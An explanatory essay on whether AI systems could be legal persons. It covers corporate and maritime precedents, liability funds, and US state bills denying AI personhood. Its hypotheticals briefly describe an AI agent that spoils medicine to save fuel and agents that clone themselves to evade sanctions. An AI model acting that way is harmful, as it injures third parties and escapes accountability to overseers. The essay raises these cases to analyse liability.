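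Under the Act, a company must take responsibility for how a car drives to get it authorised, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation if the car falls short. Parliament also created offences aimed at what people in the company do, such as withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information, with heavier penalties if somebody then dies or is seriously injured. A human being can commit these crimes with an ordinary guilty mind. Parliament did not make the company guilty of speeding or dangerous driving in the driver's place. If an authorised car kills a pedestrian and everyone at the company was careful and honest, there may be no criminal, and Parliament seems to have accepted that.

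## Whether an AI system could be a legal person

A legislature could make an AI system a legal person, able to own money and owe damages in its own name. Someone harmed by the system could then sue it, even if everyone behind it had been careful and honest. Nobody would first have to show that the system had a mind, because the law has treated mindless things as persons for centuries.

### Monasteries, companies and ships

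Historians traditionally credit the idea of a fictional person to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote a commentary on church law in about 1250. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) explains that the idea described how a monastery could hold rights although it had no soul. The Pope stressed that these rights differed in kind from those of humans.

A company is the modern equivalent. It can own a warehouse, sign a lease and owe damages. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) gives practical reasons for this: investors can pool their money and limit what they stand to lose, and injured people have someone to sue. Some philosophers think companies also have beliefs and goals, but a court can enforce a company's debts without accepting that view.

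*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country behind a string of shell companies. Maritime law therefore lets the victim sue the ship itself. A court can have the ship arrested in port and, if nobody pays, sell it.

If a company fails, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Suing a ship does not protect its owner in this way, because the victim can usually sue the owner as well. Separate statutes do give shipowners some protection. After the container ship *Dali* brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, killing six people, its owner and manager asked a court to limit their liability to about $44 million. But a legislature could abolish those statutory limits and still let people sue ships.

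### A bundle of rights and duties

The legal philosopher Visa Kurki compares legal personhood to ownership, which consists of many separate rights and duties. A company can own land but can't vote or marry, and a baby can inherit a house but can't sign a contract to sell it. The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017, and human guardians act for it. Yet people often argue about AI personhood as if a system must either have everything a human being has or be a mere thing.

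An AI system could have a bank account and a duty to pay for damage without a right to vote or protection against deletion. Leibo and colleagues call one such combination "sanctionability without suffrage".

The danger in giving AI a few legal rights is that more may follow. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, an 1886 Supreme Court case began the idea that American companies have constitutional protections like those of individuals, and their rights have expanded since. Companies can now spend unlimited amounts of their own money on independent political advertising. Hoel and Aguirre fear that almost any right granted to AI would start a similar process and eventually disempower people. The history of companies makes this worry reasonable, though a legislature could reduce the risk by listing exactly what the new status includes and not calling it personhood.

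### From a trustee to an electronic person

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could be a trustee, managing money for somebody else's benefit. He imagined a gradual change in which a human trustee takes a program's advice, comes to follow it nearly every time, and finally leaves the program to do the job alone. One objection is that a program could not repay money it had lost, but Solum answered that it could carry insurance. It is harder to say whether a program could use good judgement in situations the trust's founder had never considered.

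Solum's other thought experiment was about an AI system that claims constitutional rights for its own sake. He thought there would be good reason to treat it as a person if it behaved in the right ways and scientists found that the processes behind its behaviour were similar to those of a human mind. The trustee only has to be competent and able to pay, whether or not it has feelings or there is evidence that it works like a human mind.

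In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. It presented this as a long-term option for paying compensation, alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter the following year. They wrote that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. They argued that a legal status modelled on that of human beings would give robots human rights, while one modelled on that of companies would require people to direct the robots.

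The objection about human rights applies only to an all-or-nothing legal status, which the Parliament had not proposed. The comparison with companies raises a stronger objection, because if people must direct the robot anyway, the law can make those people pay. The Commission never proposed the new status. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that any change to liability law should start by clarifying that AI systems have no legal personality.

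Leibo and colleagues revived the idea by asking which rights and duties it would be useful to give a particular AI system in a particular setting, rather than what an AI system really is. On this pragmatic view, a legislature might give a trading agent the duty to pay its debts and give a chatbot no rights or duties, even if both ran on the same model. A system would receive a legal status only if that status solved a problem that simpler rules do not.

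### Duties without rights

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a simpler approach in *Law-Following AI* (2025), in which the law would place duties directly on AI agents, such as a duty not to break into computers, without making them legal persons. Developers would have to build agents that refuse orders to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about agents that would do whatever they were told, whereas a human employee may refuse to commit a crime for her boss.

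Duties of this kind could also close the gap in vicarious liability, which leaves a pedestrian hit by a garden centre's delivery robot having to show that a human was careless. If the law required the robot to drive with reasonable care, and employers' liability extended to robots, a court could find that the robot had breached its duty and order the garden centre to pay damages, so the robot would not need money of its own.

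The proposal's weakness is that a duty means little if nobody can enforce it against whoever bears it. Courts would have to enforce these duties through developers and deployers, so the proposal works best as a way to define what those parties must answer for.

### When the fund runs out

Roman law let a slave owner set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, that a slave could use to do business. The owner was liable for that business only up to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues propose a digital version, in which an AI agent must have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do.

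Suppose a freight broker uses an AI agent to manage refrigerated lorries. The agent has a fund of $2 million, made up of $500,000 in cash and an insurance policy for the rest. To save fuel, it turns off the cooling on a dozen lorries, and $10 million worth of other people's medicine spoils. Assume that the law requires compensation whether or not anyone was careless, and that the broker can afford to pay it. Who bears the loss depends on the arrangement:

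| Arrangement | Fund pays | Broker pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is a legal person, and the broker's liability stops at the fund | $2 million | Nothing more | $8 million |
| Agent is a legal person, and the broker owes whatever the fund cannot cover | $2 million | $8 million | Nothing |
| Agent is not a legal person, and the broker runs it directly, with no separate fund | – | $10 million | Nothing |
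| Agent is not a legal person, but belongs to a subsidiary company whose only asset is the fund | $2 million | Nothing more | $8 million |

In *Of, For, and By the People*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant object to electronic persons because they would be difficult to hold accountable for violating other people's rights. They also warn that people could use electronic persons to shield themselves from the consequences of their own conduct. Bryson still opposes the idea in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026).

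They are right if liability is limited, because the broker then keeps the profits from the agent and leaves most of the loss to strangers. Governments have done much the same with a legal person they had created. In 1985 the International Tin Council, which more than 20 countries had set up to steady the price of tin, ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court held that creditors could not sue the member countries, because the debts belonged to the Council. The countries later paid part of the debt in a settlement.

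The limit also makes the broker less careful. Suppose an alarm costing $300,000 would have cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 2%. If the broker had to cover the whole loss, the alarm would save it 8% of $10 million, or $800,000, on average. If its losses were capped at $2 million, the alarm would save it only $160,000 and would not be worth buying, even if an insurer priced the risk perfectly. The alarm would pay for itself only if the fund exceeded $3.75 million, and even then the victims of a $10 million loss could be more than $6 million short. Kalantry adds that nobody knows how much harm AI systems can do, so nobody can be sure a fund is large enough.

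People could use the agent to avoid liability only if the law limited their liability for it. The law can grant legal personhood without that limit. A Scottish partnership, for example, is a legal person, but its partners still owe its debts. The objection is therefore about limited liability, and it applies just as strongly to the subsidiary company in the last row, which needs no new law. Courts can sometimes make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, but Kalantry notes that they rarely do.

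Under this defence, however, personhood adds little. If the broker must pay whatever the fund can't, the main advantage of a separate fund is that some money will be there if the broker goes bankrupt. Compulsory insurance, which drivers have had to carry for decades, gives victims the same protection without making the AI system a legal person.

### Agents that nobody owns

Personhood might be more useful when there is no broker to sue. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and harms somebody years after its owner has died. They considered requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, but sponsors can die, disappear or hide. They therefore propose registering some agents as persons with money at stake. After a harmful act, a court could seize the money, cancel the registration or "arrest" the software.

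An owner's death seems easier to deal with than an owner in hiding. When a dog's owner dies, somebody inherits the dog, and the law could require an executor to take over an agent or shut it down. But someone who hides to avoid liability is unlikely to register an agent and give it a fund. Registration would work only if banks and computing companies refused to serve unregistered agents, which they could do whether or not registered agents were persons.

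A court can seize property without a legal person as the defendant. The American government sometimes sues property itself, as in *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins*, which an appeals court decided in 2008. A legislature could similarly let courts take an abandoned AI agent's money and use it to compensate victims.

Leibo and colleagues also warn that an agent under sanctions could clone itself and start again with new credentials, much as some company directors close an indebted business and open another. They suggest permanent identifiers and records of which agent created which. These would help trace any agent. Ships don't pose the same problem, because an arrested ship can't escape by copying itself.

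### The states that have said no

In 2022, Idaho became the first US state to rule out AI personhood. Its statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" but lets existing companies keep theirs. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

AI was not always the main concern. Utah's law also covers weather and plants. Tony Rost, who runs a group called The Harder Problem, reports in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that a bill in Washington state copied Utah's list after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to a river.

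More recent bills focus on AI. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In April, Tennessee enacted one that excludes AI, software and machines of any type from the meaning of "person" in state law. It passed by votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, and took effect on 23 April, according to the law firm Orrick.

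A Missouri bill that had included an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" passed the Senate in May, but a House committee voted against it six days later (FastDemocracy). In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed a law under which AI could not be considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts related bills in 12 states and laws in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. In November, Hoel and Aguirre also reported that at least four states had a ban. They say Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run by itself, which is close to the opposite of a ban.

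### Three claims in one bill

*H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in the Ohio General Assembly in 2025, goes further than any of the four laws. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and bar them from being legal persons, owning property, managing companies and marrying. Owners or users would be responsible for any harm their AI systems cause, and developers would be liable for defects.

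The bill thus combines a claim that AI has no mind, a claim that it has no legal standing, and a rule that humans pay. Other laws contain only one of these:

| Law or bill | AI has no mind | AI has no legal standing | Humans pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Ohio House Bill 469 (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's AB 316 | Not stated | Not stated | Partly, by barring the defence that the AI acted autonomously |

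A rule that humans must pay for harm caused by AI systems does not depend on whether those systems have minds or legal standing. The owner of a boiler that explodes may have to pay for the damage, though the boiler has neither. A dog has a mind but no legal standing, and its owner may have to pay if it bites someone. A Scottish partnership has legal standing but no mind, and its partners are liable for its debts. A delivery driver has both, and her employer still pays when she hits a cyclist at work.

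The other claims don't make anybody pay either. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's hip in Idaho, the ban on AI personhood only prevents her from suing the robot. She still has to prove her case against the garden centre or the manufacturer under the same rules as before.

The liability provisions are the parts of Ohio's bill that would help her. One would let claimants recover from a parent company that had deliberately given an AI subsidiary too little money to pay damages, which would deal with the freight broker's subsidiary. Another would stop companies from escaping liability merely by calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained". The drafting needs work, though. The bill makes owners responsible for any harm and defines "owner" to include anyone who "creates" an AI system, yet elsewhere it protects developers from liability for misuse unless they were negligent or the design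 was defective. A court would have to decide which rule applied to a company that both built and ran its system.

### A clear line or a closed question

Supporters of these laws mainly want to stop companies from blaming their machines. Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes Claggett's bill as an attempt to outlaw the excuse "it wasn't me, the AI did it". Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told SAN that he wanted to act early so that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Tennessee's sponsors were also responding to companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

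There is a good case for ruling out legal personhood for AI early, because it is easier to refuse a legal status than to withdraw it once businesses depend on it. A flat rule also spares courts from hearing evidence about each chatbot's inner life. The law professor Michael Froomkin told SAN that if programs were persons, their builders might argue that they were not responsible for what the programs do. Air Canada has already seemed to suggest that its chatbot was responsible for itself. But Froomkin also thought lawmakers had a more pressing problem, because in some states it is unclear whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and the liability rules for the two are very different.

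The sponsors' other reasons are weaker. In Idaho, Representative Tammy Nichols said, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences." A limited status like a company's would not make children inferior. In Utah, Representative Brooks argued that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". Kalantry, who also opposes AI personhood, replies that that argument can't explain why both states treat companies as persons.

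Critics' main objection is that the laws settle a scientific question by vote. According to Rost, when Claggett was asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he appealed to the belief that human beings are made in God's image. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that some AI system would have inner experience within a decade. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects that the laws close the question permanently, for later systems as well as today's.

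A legislature can repeal its own statutes, so "permanently" is too strong. But repeal takes effort, and few politicians would want to campaign for the rights of machines. Rost proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a report by a body such as the National Academies trigger a review. Rost's model is Britain's law on animal sentience, which set up a committee to advise the government. That law names the animals it covers, but ministers can add other invertebrates without a new Act of Parliament.

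An expiry date would suit the ban on legal standing, because the ban is a practical choice that may need to change. The declaration that AI has no mind is harder to defend, even if it lasted only ten years. If engineers built a system that could suffer, Ohio's courts would have to treat it as nonsentient "for all purposes". Claggett could delete the declaration from his bill without making it easier for companies to blame their machines.
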